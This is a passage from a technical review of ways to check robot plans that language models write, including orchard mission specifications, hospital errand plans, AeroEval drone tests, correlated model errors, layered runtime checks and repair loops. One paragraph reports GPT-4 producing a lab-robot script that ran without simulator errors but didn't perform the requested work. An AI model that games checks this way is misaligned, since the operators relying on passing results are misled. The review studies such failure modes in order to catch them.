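Better models help, but a reviewer can make the same mistakes as the planner. Erdogan and colleagues used the same model, Qwen3-32B, to write several candidate plans and to choose among them. The share of fully correct plans rose from 76.1% to 82.4% when they used six candidates, the reviewer and a final filter for objects that weren't in the scene. The average time rose from under 6 seconds to almost 33. They didn't test six candidates without the reviewer, so it is unclear how much the review contributed.

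### A specification written without seeing the plan

A reviewer that sees the plan may accept its interpretation of the request too easily. Zuzuárregui and Carpin (2026), in *As You Wish*, try to avoid this by having a second model interpret the request separately. They extended their orchard robot's planner, which already checked syntax but occasionally produced missions that didn't match what the user wanted. The new system works in five steps:

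1. Two language-model agents receive the request, the robot's list of actions and a map of the farm. One writes the mission. The other writes a temporal-logic specification without seeing the mission.
2. Programs check the syntax of both and return any errors.
3. The system compares how many tasks each agent found in the request. The agents share nothing else at this stage, because in early experiments even trivial information from one agent biased the other.
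4. A program called Spot generates sample runs that satisfy the specification. A third model, the arbiter, reads the request and the sample runs and decides whether they match. If they don't, the specification agent tries again.
5. Once the arbiter approves, the model checker SPIN tests whether every run of the mission satisfies the specification. If not, the mission agent tries again.

Both agents used Claude Sonnet 4, and the arbiter was GPT-5, which comes from a different provider. The system allowed ten retries per mission.

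One request asks the robot to go to the northernmost tree and measure the temperature. If it is below 30°C, the robot should measure carbon dioxide, and otherwise it should take a thermal picture. In simplified notation, the specification is:

`at_north_tree and X (measure_temp and X ((below_30 and X measure_co2) or (not below_30 and X thermal_picture)))`

Few farmers could check this formula, but the sample runs are much easier to read. In one, the robot goes to the tree, measures the temperature, gets a low reading and then measures carbon dioxide. Anyone who knows the request can see that this run matches it.

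Zuzuárregui and Carpin tested 14 requests, five times each. "Explicit" requests give exact conditions, such as "less than 30°C", while "implicit" ones use vaguer words, such as "low". The remaining requests came from farmers. A conflict means the arbiter rejected the sample runs or SPIN found that the mission violated the specification. A recovery means the system then resolved the conflict and produced the right mission.

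| Requests | Successful runs | Conflicts | Recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 explicit | 24 of 25 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 implicit | 19 of 25 | 10 | 5 |
| 4 from farmers | 20 of 20 | 0 | 0 |
| All 14 | 63 of 70 | 16 | 10 |

Six of the seven failures came from two implicit requests, each of which succeeded in two of five attempts. One asked for samples in the north, centre and east of the orchard. The other had nested if-else conditions, and its explicit version succeeded every time. This suggests that vague wording made the task harder, but with only five attempts at each version, the difference could be chance. Another request succeeded in all five attempts with either wording.

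A run counted as successful only if all three models agreed, SPIN verified the mission and the mission did what the user intended. The conflict counts suggest that six of the seven failures were disagreements the system couldn't resolve. The seventh has no recorded conflict. The agents may never have agreed on the number of tasks, so the run never reached the arbiter, or the system may have approved the wrong mission. The results don't show which happened, but the difference matters because in the first case the robot stays where it is and in the second it does the wrong job.

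Some of the ten recoveries may have started with a correct mission, because a conflict can also arise when the mission is right and the specification is wrong. Zuzuárregui and Carpin don't report how many missions were correct before verification, so their study shows that the whole process usually ends with a good mission, but not how many bad missions the check catches.

When the mission and the specification conflict, the system first assumes that the specification is wrong. Once the arbiter approves the specification, the system assumes that any remaining fault is in the mission. Without this rule, both agents could keep changing their answers without ever agreeing. But if the arbiter approves a faulty specification, the planner may have to change a correct plan. Suppose the planner writes Plan A, but the specification wrongly requires the urine sample and the arbiter misses the error.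 The model checker would reject Plan A, and the planner would have to rewrite it until it matched the specification, which could turn it into Plan E.

### A 300-foot row in a 285-foot field

The farmers' requests came from two farms that grow vegetables such as long beans and okra. From roughly 50 requests, Zuzuárregui and Carpin chose ones the robot could carry out. One was "Plant 300 feet long bean, skip one row, plant Chinese bittermelon", which succeeded in all five attempts.

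The paper's discussion of limitations, however, describes a farmer who asked for a 300-foot row after roughly estimating the length of his field. The field measures about 285 by 275 feet, so whichever side the row followed, the robot would go at least 15 feet past the edge, where it could be in danger. The models had the field's true dimensions but didn't flag the problem.

If the test measures whether the mission follows the words of the request, 100% is a fair score here, because the farmer asked for 300 feet and the mission plants 300 feet. But he presumably wanted the row to stop at the end of his field. The mission and the specification can agree and both be wrong in the same way. Even if the mission matched what the person wanted exactly, the request itself could still be unsafe.

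The obvious protection is a rule that the robot must always stay in the field, `G in_field`, which a program can test for every mission. Zuzuárregui and Carpin also conclude that such systems need constraints that apply to every mission. Their own specifications can't express this rule because they use co-safe LTL, a restricted form of temporal logic that suits tasks that end. A finite run can satisfy a co-safe formula permanently, whatever the robot does afterwards, but a robot that has stayed in the field so far could still break `G in_field` by leaving later.

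Co-safe LTL does allow temporary prohibitions. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* gives a form that forbids something until the robot reaches a goal. For the hospital, it would be:

`(not in_isolation_corridor) U (blood_in_lab and not in_isolation_corridor)`

This keeps the robot out of the isolation corridor only until the blood sample is in the laboratory. As with SELP, the condition would also have to be derived from a request that doesn't mention the corridor. Standing prohibitions therefore need the separate rule check.

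For the same reason, the specifications can't rule out extra actions at the end. A mission that measured the temperature correctly and then planted a row of beans would still satisfy the formula for the northernmost tree. A crude comparison of the number of tasks should catch this addition, but it wouldn't catch a substitution such as Plan E, which has as many steps as Plan A.

### When to ask a question

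One orchard request was to "take 2 CO2 readings of two trees next to each other". This could mean two readings at a point between the trees, two readings at each tree, or one at each. The specification agent chose one meaning, then changed its interpretation after the arbiter rejected the sample runs. Zuzuárregui and Carpin present this as a successful correction.

But the arbiter couldn't check what the user meant either, because it had only the same sentence and background information, plus the sample runs. It could pick out the most natural meaning, which will often be the right one. A user who meant something less obvious would get the wrong measurements without learning that the system had chosen between meanings.

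A question such as "One reading at each tree, or two?" would resolve the ambiguity. This is better than asking the user to confirm a single description, because it shows both possibilities. A user who reads "take two CO2 readings" may approve it without noticing that it could mean either.

Asking the user a question is useful when different interpretations of a request lead to different plans. If Ward 3 holds only one blood sample, the system doesn't need to ask which one "the blood sample" means. The system can find ambiguous requests by interpreting each request several times and comparing the results. A disagreement between the mission and specification agents is a similar warning. The orchard system retries when this happens, but it could ask the user instead, at least when both interpretations seem reasonable.

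*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* argues that a robot should weigh the burden of getting more information against the consequences of acting without it. Suppose answering a question takes a nurse 20 seconds, and fetching the wrong sample wastes 15 minutes. If the answer always prevents the mistake, asking saves time on average whenever the chance of a mistake is above 20/900, or about 2%. If a mix-up could delay a diagnosis, the threshold should be lower.

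That chance is hard to estimate. In its own tests, SafeGate asked about too few ambiguous commands, while GPT-4o alone asked about most of them but also held up many safe commands. A hospital could avoid many questions by having staff select the sample from a list or scan its barcode when they make the request.

### What a second opinion is worth

A second interpretation of a request adds assurance only to the extent that its errors differ from those of the first. Suppose two models each misread 10% of requests. If their errors are independent, both misread 1% of requests, and if they choose the same wrong meaning in a third of those, they agree on a mistake in about 0.3% of requests. If instead the second model misreads half of the requests that the first misreads, and they choose the same wrong meaning in 60% of those, they agree on a mistake in 3% of requests, nine times as many.

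The 60% figure comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average. Random guessing among the wrong answers would give 33%. In another set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing.

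Using a different provider helped only a little. Sharing a developer raised models' agreement on wrong answers by about 2 percentage points in one set and 7 in the other, after accounting for accuracy and, in the larger set, other features such as architecture. More accurate models also tended to make more similar mistakes. These were exam questions, so the percentages may not apply to robot requests. Still, GPT-5 is probably a less independent arbiter of Claude's work than you would expect from another company's model. The mission and specification agents are even less independent of each other, because they are the same model with different instructions.

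Repeating the question doesn't solve this either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which models answered each question 50 times. On most of the graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, but 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. The model and questions differ from those in the orchard study, but the result is a good reason not to treat consistent answers as proof.

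Even different models can make the same mistake if they receive the same wrong information. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* warns that a mistaken object association can affect the specification, the robot's actions and its record of the world at once, so agreement among them may just reflect the shared mistake. If the hospital's object list swaps the labels of the two tubes, the planner and the specification agent will both use the name `blood_sample` for the urine sample, and every comparison of names will pass.

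A human arbiter can supply information that no model has about what the requester meant. The orchard system lets a person judge the sample runs, but the experiments used only the automated arbiter, so they don't show how well people do this. The arbiter should preferably be the person who made the request, because a colleague may know the orchard better than a language model does but would still have to guess whether the farmer wanted one reading per tree or two.

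People can approve wrong plans too. A nurse who has approved fifty correct plans may barely read the next one, and a few sample runs may not include the one that goes wrong. The user may also be mistaken. The farmer thought his field was about 300 feet long, so he would probably have approved "plant a 300-foot row". He would be more likely to notice the problem if the approval screen showed a map with the last 15 feet of the row outside the field.

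## Which errors each check catches that the others miss

The table below shows the results of all the checks on the hospital plans, with separate columns for feasibility on paper and in space. It includes Plan A on the day a porter leaves a bed in the main corridor, and a new Plan F, which contains no actions. A dash means the plan has no complete trace to test.

| Plan | Syntax | Feasible on paper | Feasible in space | Rules | Intent |
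|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the good plan | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| B: uses the unknown action `deliver` | **fail** | – | – | – | – |
| C: picks up the sample before driving to it | pass | **fail** | – | – | – |
| A, with a bed in the main corridor | pass | pass | **fail** | pass | pass |
| D: takes the isolation corridor | pass | pass | pass | **fail** | pass |
| E: takes the urine sample | pass | pass | pass | pass | **fail** |
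| F: does nothing | pass | pass | pass | pass | **fail** |

Each faulty plan fails in one column, but a full simulation would also stop Plan B at the unknown action and Plan C at a sample out of reach. For a plain list of actions, the syntax check and the check on paper therefore mainly save time and give clearer error messages. They matter more when a plan has branches, because a simulation tests only the branches it runs. Plans D, E and F would run without errors in any simulator, so simulation can't replace the checks that catch them.

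### The plan that does nothing

Plan F is an empty list. It contains no unknown actions and no preconditions that could fail, and the robot never moves, so a bed in the corridor makes no difference. Its trace has a single state in which the robot carries nothing, so both hospital rules hold. The robot also ends at the dock, as the nurse asked. Only the intent check rejects the plan, because the blood sample is still in Ward 3.

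A validator such as VAL would also reject Plan F when it tests the goal, but the goal itself describes what the nurse wants. Requiring at least one action wouldn't help, because the robot could drive to Ward 3, along the main corridor, through the laboratory and back to the dock with an empty gripper, and still pass the same checks as Plan F.

Repeated correction can push a planner towards such plans. While the bed blocks the main corridor, no plan can deliver the sample without breaking Rule 1, so a planner that keeps revising until its plan passes the feasibility and rule checks can only end up with one that doesn't deliver the sample. Li and colleagues describe a real case in which GPT-4 wrote scripts for a laboratory liquid-handling robot and received error messages from the manufacturer's simulator. For one long protocol, GPT-4 worked around the errors and produced a script that ran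 without them but didn't perform the requested operations. They also describe a benchmark of factory control programs in which the obvious safety rule for a valve would have passed sabotaged programs that never finish.

### What AeroEval's checks caught

The hospital plans are invented so that each one has a single fault. AeroEval, the drone system built by Astu and colleagues, shows how checks complement each other on programs that a language model actually wrote. It has four stages:

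| Stage | How it decides | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | a parser reads the Python program | malformed code |
| Interface use | a program looks up each function, and a language model reviews the order of calls | a function the drone doesn't have |
| Intent | a language model compares the program with the request | a delivery that never returns to the depot |
| Flight path | the program runs in a simulator, then a numerical comparison or a language model judges the flight | a collision with a building |

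The flight-path stage checks whether the drone avoided collisions, stayed out of no-fly regions and surveyed the right area, so it tests intent as well as feasibility and rules.

Astu and colleagues compared the stages by running five kinds of mission ten times each: delivery, farm survey, cable inspection, radio-tower inspection, and finding and following a target. They allowed up to three rewrites per run.

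| Checks in use | Mean success | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax, interface and intent (the code checks) | 44% | 31% to 58% |
| Flight path only | 56% | 42% to 69% |
| All four | 88% | 76% to 94% |

With only the code checks, the drone hit a building in 8 of 10 deliveries. All ten farm surveys began at the wrong edge of the field, and all ten tower inspections flew at the wrong altitude or left gaps in coverage. Those 28 runs were the only failures, which implies that cable inspection and target tracking succeeded every time. The 44% success rate therefore averages missions where the code checks were enough with missions where they almost never were, and a different mix of missions would give a very different figure.

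The farm surveys also included an intent error that could not be seen in the program text. The drone started at a different edge from the one the mission specified, and this was visible only in the flight path.

With only the flight-path check, 4 of 10 tracking programs used the drone's software incorrectly, and 8 of 10 tower inspections had too low an altitude or too wide a spacing. The flight-path check is supposed to test both altitude and spacing, so some of these inspection failures probably reflect unsuccessful repairs rather than undetected faults.

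In their main experiment, Astu and colleagues allowed up to 15 programs per run, counting the first. They call the five kinds of mission analytical because the drone also has to interpret what its sensors detect. They also tested simpler navigation tasks, such as flying a square at a set height:

| Missions | Model | Successes without AeroEval | Successes with AeroEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | o3-mini | 11 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
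| Analytical | o3-mini | 17 of 50 | 44 of 50 |
| Analytical | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21 of 50 | 47 of 50 |

AeroEval completed nine tasks that had failed before and failed one that had succeeded. The navigation system already used feedback from a simulator, so its improvement isn't just the effect of adding simulator feedback.

Across the analytical missions, o3-mini wrote 293 programs, and 151 passed the code checks. About two-thirds of those (103) then failed the flight-path check in simulation: 64 tower inspections, 27 farm surveys and 12 deliveries.

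### Who judged success, and what trying again contributed

A run counted as successful if it ended with a program that AeroEval's own checks accepted. For navigation tasks, the flight-path check tests numerically whether every waypoint is within 2 metres of a reference path. For analytical missions, a language model reads a list of the drone's positions and a written description of the surroundings, then decides whether the drone hit anything or missed part of the area. No separate program calculates the geometry. Astu and colleagues acknowledge that the default of using o3-mini for both writing and judging may produce correlated errors.

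In a comparison with experts on 15 flights, this judge accepted all three good flights but also 3 of the 12 bad ones. With so few flights, the true rate of false acceptance could be anywhere from about 5% to 57%. Even a fairly low rate matters, because the system keeps submitting new programs until one passes. If the judge accepted one bad flight in ten, its 103 rejections would imply that it also accepted about 11 bad flights, nearly a quarter of all the programs that passed.

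Part of the improvement also comes from retries. The original generator had one attempt at each analytical mission, while AeroEval allowed up to 15. If attempts were independent, each kind of mission kept its original success rate, and a perfect judge picked out the first good program, 15 attempts without feedback would succeed in about 75% of runs. That estimate rests on only ten runs per mission, but it suggests that retries could explain much of the rise from 34% to 88%. The best sign that the feedback itself helped is tower inspection, which the original generator never completed and AeroEval completed in 6 of 10 runs.

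The 88% in the comparison of stages is also hard to reconcile with the main experiment, which gave the same figure but allowed many more programs. The six successful tower inspections in the main experiment needed about 11 programs each on average, while the comparison allowed only four. If the 88% depends on the higher limit, combining the checks helps less than the comparison suggests.

AeroEval is cheap to run but can be slow. With o3-mini, each round of generation and checking cost about 3 cents and took between 49 seconds and almost 10 minutes, excluding simulation. Including simulation, a successful run took from about 2 minutes for target tracking to 2.4 hours for tower inspection.

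Astu and colleagues also flew three accepted programs on a small real drone, once each, after an expert had reviewed them. All three missions succeeded, but with only three flights, the true failure rate could still be as high as 63% (at 95% confidence). The drone also flew shortened distances in an open field, which is a poor test of whether it will avoid buildings.

### The same pattern in factories and warehouses

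In Zhou and colleagues' work on factory robots, all 21 programs written using manuals and examples had a valid structure, but a content review of ten of them flagged four for faults such as missing tools or excessive speed. Simulation exposed a suction-tool fault that the content review caught only in part, because the review didn't model the tool's geometry.

Li and colleagues report a similar gap for programs that control factory equipment. Several methods scored within 10 points of one another on a static measure of the programs' structure. When the programs ran on a live controller, the best method scored 52 and the others scored between 22 and 31.

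*CT-SAFR* (Temel, 2026) tested a simulated warehouse robot with one layer of checking removed at a time. The language model's outputs were unsafe 18.3% of the time with no checks and 2.4% with all of them. The rate was 5.8% without the structural check, 9.2% without the physical check, and 12.7% without the check for contradictions and false statements. However, the results are inconsistent, which weakens them as evidence that every layer contributes. The physical check alone left 9.3% of outputs unsafe, but adding the structural check raised this to 12.7%, and an extra filter shouldn't make more outputs unsafe. The study also used only one simulated warehouse and an old 7-billion-parameter model, so it adds little to the evidence from AeroEval.

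### Why checking once is not enough

Some of AeroEval's faults appeared only when the program ran. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues make a more general argument. They claim that no single layer of checking can be enough, however good it is, because the information it needs becomes available at different times. They distinguish three sets of information and illustrate them with a robot that visits residents in a care home:

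| Set | Available | What it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| I_U | before anyone observes the surroundings | the request, the policies and the user's role | the robot must not disturb residents during rest periods |
| I_O | after sensing, before movement | sensor data, the estimated state of the world and the conditions in which the robot may operate | Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure |
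| I_F | during movement | the robot's actual motion and control commands | a resident steps into the corridor |

Each set also includes everything in the sets above it, plus information that can change the correct verdict. For example, two hospital errands can have the same request and plan, but a bed blocks the main corridor during one of them. A check that uses only I_U has the same information about both errands, so it must give both the same verdict and get one wrong. Similarly, two errands can start with the same plan and a clear corridor, but a person steps in front of the robot during one of them. A check that uses only the information available at the start must get one of these wrong too.

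Bensalem and colleagues then set three requirements. The system must authorise the request before the robot acts, because people often can't undo a physical action. It must observe the surroundings instead of assuming what they are like. And it must check the motion while the motion is happening. They argue that merging any two of the stages causes a problem:

- If one stage handles the request and the surroundings, it either judges the corridor without looking or authorises the request too late.
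- If one stage handles the surroundings and the motion, the motion controller has no settled decision about whether the robot may operate there at all.
- If one stage handles the request and the motion, it still has to run at two separate times.

*Soteria* offers some evidence from software agents on whether to check plans before or during execution. On an airline benchmark, plans from two language models led to 13 and 27 policy violations. Verifying the plans before execution reduced these only to 10 and 24. Splitting the plans into smaller ones and adding a monitor that enforced the policies during execution brought both to zero.

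### Could one late check do everything?

One objection is that I_F contains all the information in I_U and I_O, so a single check run once I_F is available could evaluate the request, the corridor and the motion together.

But such a check would come too late to prevent some of the harm, because it has no information about the robot's motion until the robot is moving. It could report that Plan D had taken a sample through the isolation corridor, but it couldn't reverse the contamination. The component could instead check the request before departure, the corridor before entering it and the motion throughout. But then, Bensalem and colleagues argue, it contains the three stages. Hiding the boundaries between them only makes the system harder to audit, because nobody can measure each stage's error rate separately.

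This reply is convincing about when to check, but less so about how many layers a system needs, because one program that runs at three different times meets all the timing requirements. If that program counts as three hidden layers, the claim that three layers are necessary is true almost by definition. Keeping the stages separately testable is still good advice.

The boundary between checking the request and checking the surroundings is also weaker than the argument suggests. Bensalem and colleagues require the system to authorise the request before it observes anything, but the irreversibility of actions only justifies checking before the robot acts. A corridor camera could show the bed while the robot is still at its dock, and one check could then judge the request, the rules and the corridor together. Observation can itself do harm, as in their example of a camera in a bathroom, but an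 intent check often requires it. For example, "the blood sample" is ambiguous if Ward 3 has more than one.

The argument also doesn't show that syntax, feasibility, rules and intent need separate checks. Bensalem and colleagues put a version of all four in the layer that uses I_U. For the hospital, their argument mainly supports repeating the feasibility check as new information arrives. Gao and colleagues also suggest shorter plans and checks at each step.

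This design's guarantee covers safety but not usefulness. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that a layer could block every action and still count as safe. The result would be the same as with Plan F, but the intent check wouldn't catch this fault, because the plan itself was fine and another check blocked it. To find the fault, a hospital would have to count how many good plans its checks reject.

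### What is lost by merging intent and rules

Bensalem and colleagues combine intent, policy and ethics in one layer, though by their argument a designer could split that layer further. The disadvantage of combining them depends on whether the layer reports which part of the check failed.

Suppose the checker rejects Plan D and Plan E with the same message. That message wouldn't show that Plan D needs a different route, which the planner can find without asking anyone, while Plan E requires rechecking what the nurse asked for. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) describes a system that judges the goal separately from the plan. It refuses requests with unsafe goals before planning starts. If the plan breaks a rule, the planner revises it and can keep the safe part at the beginning.

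The two kinds of error also differ in who can approve the plan anyway. If a nurse replies that she did want the urine sample after all, Plan E is right. She can't approve Plan D in the same way, because Rule 1 belongs to the infection-control team. If the system asks "Is this what you want?" and treats a yes as approval of everything in the layer, it lets her waive a rule she has no authority to change.

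Merging is even riskier when a language model gives the plan one overall score. Plan D does exactly what the nurse asked and gets the sample to the laboratory sooner, so a high score for intent could outweigh the broken rule. A single error rate for the layer would also hide how much less reliable a judgment about what a sentence means is than an exact test of two short formulas. Bensalem and colleagues see the same problem in a single late check with hidden stages.

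### Errors that pass all four checks

Plan A can pass every check and still go wrong. One cause is **wrong perception**, such as an object list that swaps the labels of the two tubes. All the checks take the state of the world from that list and the map, so passing several checks doesn't provide independent evidence. If the list has such an error on 1% of errands, more checks that rely on it can't bring the rate of wrong deliveries below 1%.

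*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* notes that such a mistake may stay hidden until a later physical interaction. In the hospital, staff might not notice the swap until a technician tests the sample. A barcode scan at pickup, which doesn't rely on the list, would reveal it earlier.

A **missing rule** is harder to find. Suppose blood samples must stay upright, but nobody has written that down, and Plan A lays the tube on its side. The plan passes all four checks because its syntax is right, the robot can carry it out, no listed rule forbids it, and the nurse didn't mention keeping the tube upright. Checking later, which helps with the bed in the corridor, doesn't help here. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) explains that a filter that corrects actions during execution can block only the violations its model can predict. If the model doesn't include the tube's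 orientation, the filter won't correct it.

The user and the checker can also share a **misreading of the situation**. Suppose the nurse wants a particular patient's blood sample and believes it is in Ward 3, but a colleague has moved it to Ward 4. The only sample left in Ward 3 belongs to someone else. The plan follows the request exactly, and the nurse approves an accurate description of it. The farmer who asked for a 300-foot row in a shorter field made a similar mistake. Naming the patient in the request would let the system detect the mismatch, if it can read the label on the tube.

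### Harm after the task ends

A trace ends with the plan's last action, but a danger can remain afterwards. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 243 household tasks in a text-based simulator. Each scene contained 12 potential hazards on average, about five during the task and seven after it. For example, a metal spoon in the microwave is a hazard while the robot heats a potato, and a stove left on or a fridge left open is a hazard afterwards.

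The best of the nine models, Gemini-3-pro, reached the goal in 90% of tasks and did so safely in 78%. It had examples of safe plans and written safety guidelines, and it reviewed its own plan before carrying it out. Hazards left behind at the end accounted for 62% of its unsafe tasks. On average across the models, 67% of unsafe tasks involved hazards only during the task, 19% only afterwards and 14% both. Avoiding danger at each step and leaving a safe scene may therefore be partly separate skills. Newer models would probably score higher on both.

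Some safety tests leave out the end state. *EMBGuard* (2026) evaluates a guard for household robots on a benchmark where some safety conditions apply before each action and others apply only when the task is over. The evaluation used only the conditions that apply before an action, so a good result wouldn't show that the robot turns off the stove when it has finished.

When someone has thought of the hazard in advance, the rule check can cover it. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) treats a running tap as an obligation that the robot must meet before the task ends. The robot doesn't have to turn the tap off at once, because it may still need the water. The rule has the same form as the hospital's Rule 2:

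`G (tap_on implies F not tap_on)`

Other harm begins only after the last state, so no condition on the trace can describe it. Suppose Plan A puts the blood sample on a laboratory bench after the technicians have gone home, and by morning the sample is useless. The trace still ends as the nurse asked, with the sample in the laboratory and the robot at its dock. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends a final safety check that includes clean-up and hand-over, such as returning a tool to an authorised person. For the hospital, this could mean treating the errand as incomplete until a technician confirms receiving the sample.

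## What happens when a check fails

After the checks, a system can accept the plan, repair it, ask a person or refuse the request. The right verdict depends mostly on who can correct the fault:

| Situation in the hospital | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A passes every check | accept | nothing needs fixing |
| Plan D takes the isolation corridor | repair | the map shows another permitted route |
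| Ward 3 holds two blood samples | ask | only the nurse knows which one she meant |
| A bed blocks the main corridor | ask | no plan can work until someone moves the bed |
| A visitor wants a patient's sample brought to the car park | refuse | no version of this errand is acceptable |

SafeGate can authorise, defer or reject a command, which corresponds to accepting, asking or refusing. This check happens before a plan exists, so there is nothing to repair yet.

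Refusing can also do harm. If the robot refuses an urgent errand and nobody notices, the sample stays in Ward 3. The system therefore has to report a refusal to someone who can get the job done another way.

### Which check goes first

Fast, exact checks should usually run first, because a plan that fails one never reaches the slow ones. If plans fail the checks independently, the average checking time is lowest when the checks run in increasing order of running time divided by the chance of rejection. Suppose a fast check takes 0.01 seconds and rejects 10% of plans, while a simulation takes 60 seconds and rejects 30%. Running the fast check first takes an average of about 54 seconds per plan, compared with about 60 if the simulation runs first. Exact checks also give more reliable error messages, so the planner is less likely to change a plan that had nothing wrong with it.

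The exception is an unsafe request, which the system should stop before planning begins, even if judging it takes a slow language model. If the request enters the repair loop, each new attempt is another chance for a harmful plan to pass the checks. If the checks wrongly pass 5% of harmful plans and the planner makes seven independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes is about 30%. The plan still needs its own checks, because a harmless request can produce a plan like Plan D.

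### A repair loop, step by step

1. The failed check produces a structured error.
2. The planner receives the request, its last plan and the errors so far, and writes a new plan.
3. Every check runs again from the start.
4. If no plan passes within a fixed number of attempts, the system stops and hands the request to a person.

For Plan D, the structured error could be:

```
check:        rules
failed step:  3, go(isolation_corridor)
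rule:         Rule 1, no samples in the isolation corridor
observed:     robot is carrying blood_sample
alternatives: go(main_corridor), place(blood_sample, ward3)
```

The last line probably helps most. Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, had two small language models write plans for 50 text-based games, with up to four attempts per game. They varied only what the model received after a failure:

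| Feedback | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| bare rejection | 28% | 16% |
| failed step and rejected command | 36% | 18% |
| the same plus permitted commands, in prose | 70% | 58% |
| the same plus permitted commands, in labelled fields | 72% | 58% |

On 15 of the games, the two models also got up to eight attempts. When told only that an attempt had been rejected, neither model solved more games with eight attempts than with four. The games took only two steps to win, so a list of up to 12 permitted commands may often have included the winning one. A list of permitted actions would reveal less of a long robot plan.

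An alternative can also be permitted at one step and still ruin the plan. Here is how a clumsy planner might repair Plan D:

| Attempt | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plan D | | breaks Rule 1 |
| 1 | puts the sample back in Ward 3, then takes the isolation corridor | breaks Rule 2, because the sample never reaches the laboratory |
| 2 | keeps the sample and drives straight from Ward 3 to the laboratory | infeasible, because the map has no such route |
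| 3 | takes the isolation corridor without picking anything up | fails the intent check |
| 4 | takes the main corridor | passes (this is Plan A) |

Each attempt fixes the last reported fault but creates a new one. If the system reran only the check that had just failed, it would accept attempt 2, which nominally obeys both rules. A current model would probably choose the main corridor straight away, but the same cycle can occur in longer plans where the right fix is less obvious.

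Some repairs don't need a language model. *GAVEL* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a household-robot planner that fixes a fault without one when the action descriptions determine the correction. For example, if the robot is too far away to grasp an object, the planner inserts a step that drives it to the object. It then validates the plan again and returns only the remaining faults to the language model, for at most about five attempts. On 100 long household tasks, this raised the success rate of the small model Qwen3-8B from 41.2% to 91.8%. The same method could fix Plan C by adding a drive to Ward 3 before the pickup, but it couldn't determine which of two blood samples the nurse meant.

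### When to stop repairing

Most of the benefit of repair tends to come in the early rounds. In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) allowed up to five rounds of repair on planning problems that a language model had written in PDDL. Repair raised the success rate by 24.6 percentage points, and 17.3 of those came from the first two rounds.

Repair can also make plans worse. One correction method that Grigorev and colleagues tested on household plans left about 13.5 unnecessary actions per plan, compared with 7 to 10 in uncorrected plans. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, give a formula for when another repair is worthwhile. Let b be the probability that the current plan is good, α the chance that a repair fixes a bad plan, and β the chance that it breaks a good one. One more repair changes the probability of having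 a good plan by

`(1 − b)α − bβ`

so it helps only while b is below α / (α + β). When an exact check finds a broken precondition, b is close to zero and repair can hardly hurt. A language-model judge is different. Suppose 90% of plans are good, and the judge rejects 80% of the bad ones but also 20% of the good ones. A rejected plan then still has a 69% chance of being good. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.3, repair stops helping at 62.5%, so on average it would do more harm than good to the plans this judge rejects.

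Wu and colleagues tested their method on mathematics, code and software tools, not robots. In a deliberately difficult test on school mathematics, five forced rounds of repair cut the share of correct answers from 70.0% to 11.6%. This overstates the danger, because the repairs continued even after the checker had accepted an answer. Stopping once most of the checker's votes were favourable gave 69.0%, and their own stopping rule gave 72.2%, which is not clearly better than the 70.0% without repairs. In an easier setting, five rounds raised the share from 74.0% to 87.5%. A fixed number of repair rounds therefore limits cost and delay but doesn't guarantee that the last plan is the best. When the checker may be unreliable, Wu and colleagues suggest keeping the earlier candidate unless the new one gets clearly more votes.

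An earlier candidate plan is worth keeping only if it passed every exact check. If none did, the robot should stay at its dock while a person reviews the request, the last plan and the list of errors.

### When the plan and the specification disagree

A failed intent check shows that the plan and the specification disagree, but either could be wrong. Suppose the planner writes Plan E, which delivers the urine sample, and the specification correctly requires the blood sample. If the system treats the specification as the error and has a language model rewrite it, the new version may require the urine sample, and Plan E will then pass.

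When a check fails, the orchard system built by Zuzuárregui and Carpin first treats the specification as the source of the error. The XML schema already constrains the missions tightly, so they expected early mistakes to be in the specification's formulas. They report that this generally held in their experiments, though they call the choice of which agent to blame the system's "most philosophical limitation".

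Specifications are often the faulty part in robot safety checks too. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* compares a new system, RuleGraph, with RoboGuard, and traces every harmful plan that RoboGuard passed to an incorrect formula. In one case, the request would have left an oven running with its door open, and the formula that RoboGuard's language model wrote was:

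`G (not switchoff(oven))`

This forbids turning the oven off. A plan that turns the oven off at the end would fail the check, and a repair loop would then remove the step that made the plan safe.

To decide whether to repair the plan or the specification, the system needs evidence that is independent of both. For intent, that evidence is the request or the person who made it. A model that hasn't seen the disputed plan should write any new specification from the request alone. The repair loop shouldn't change standing rules such as Rule 1. If a good plan keeps failing Rule 1, the infection-control team should review the formula while the robot waits. The map could also be wrong, for example if it still shows a bed that a porter has moved.

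### Correcting a plan without asking

A program can also change a plan slightly and carry on. In *PEACE*, Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella (2026) describe a drone system with a safety layer between the planner and the autopilot. If a command asks for an altitude outside the permitted band, the safety layer replaces that altitude with the nearest permitted value. If a command would take the drone outside its permitted area, the safety layer aborts the command and sends the planner a structured error. However, their discussion of failures lists breaches of the altitude limit among the rejected commands, so it isn't clear that the system always corrects them. They tried 108 requests in simulation but report no success rates, so the paper doesn't show how often a correction changed a mission's outcome.

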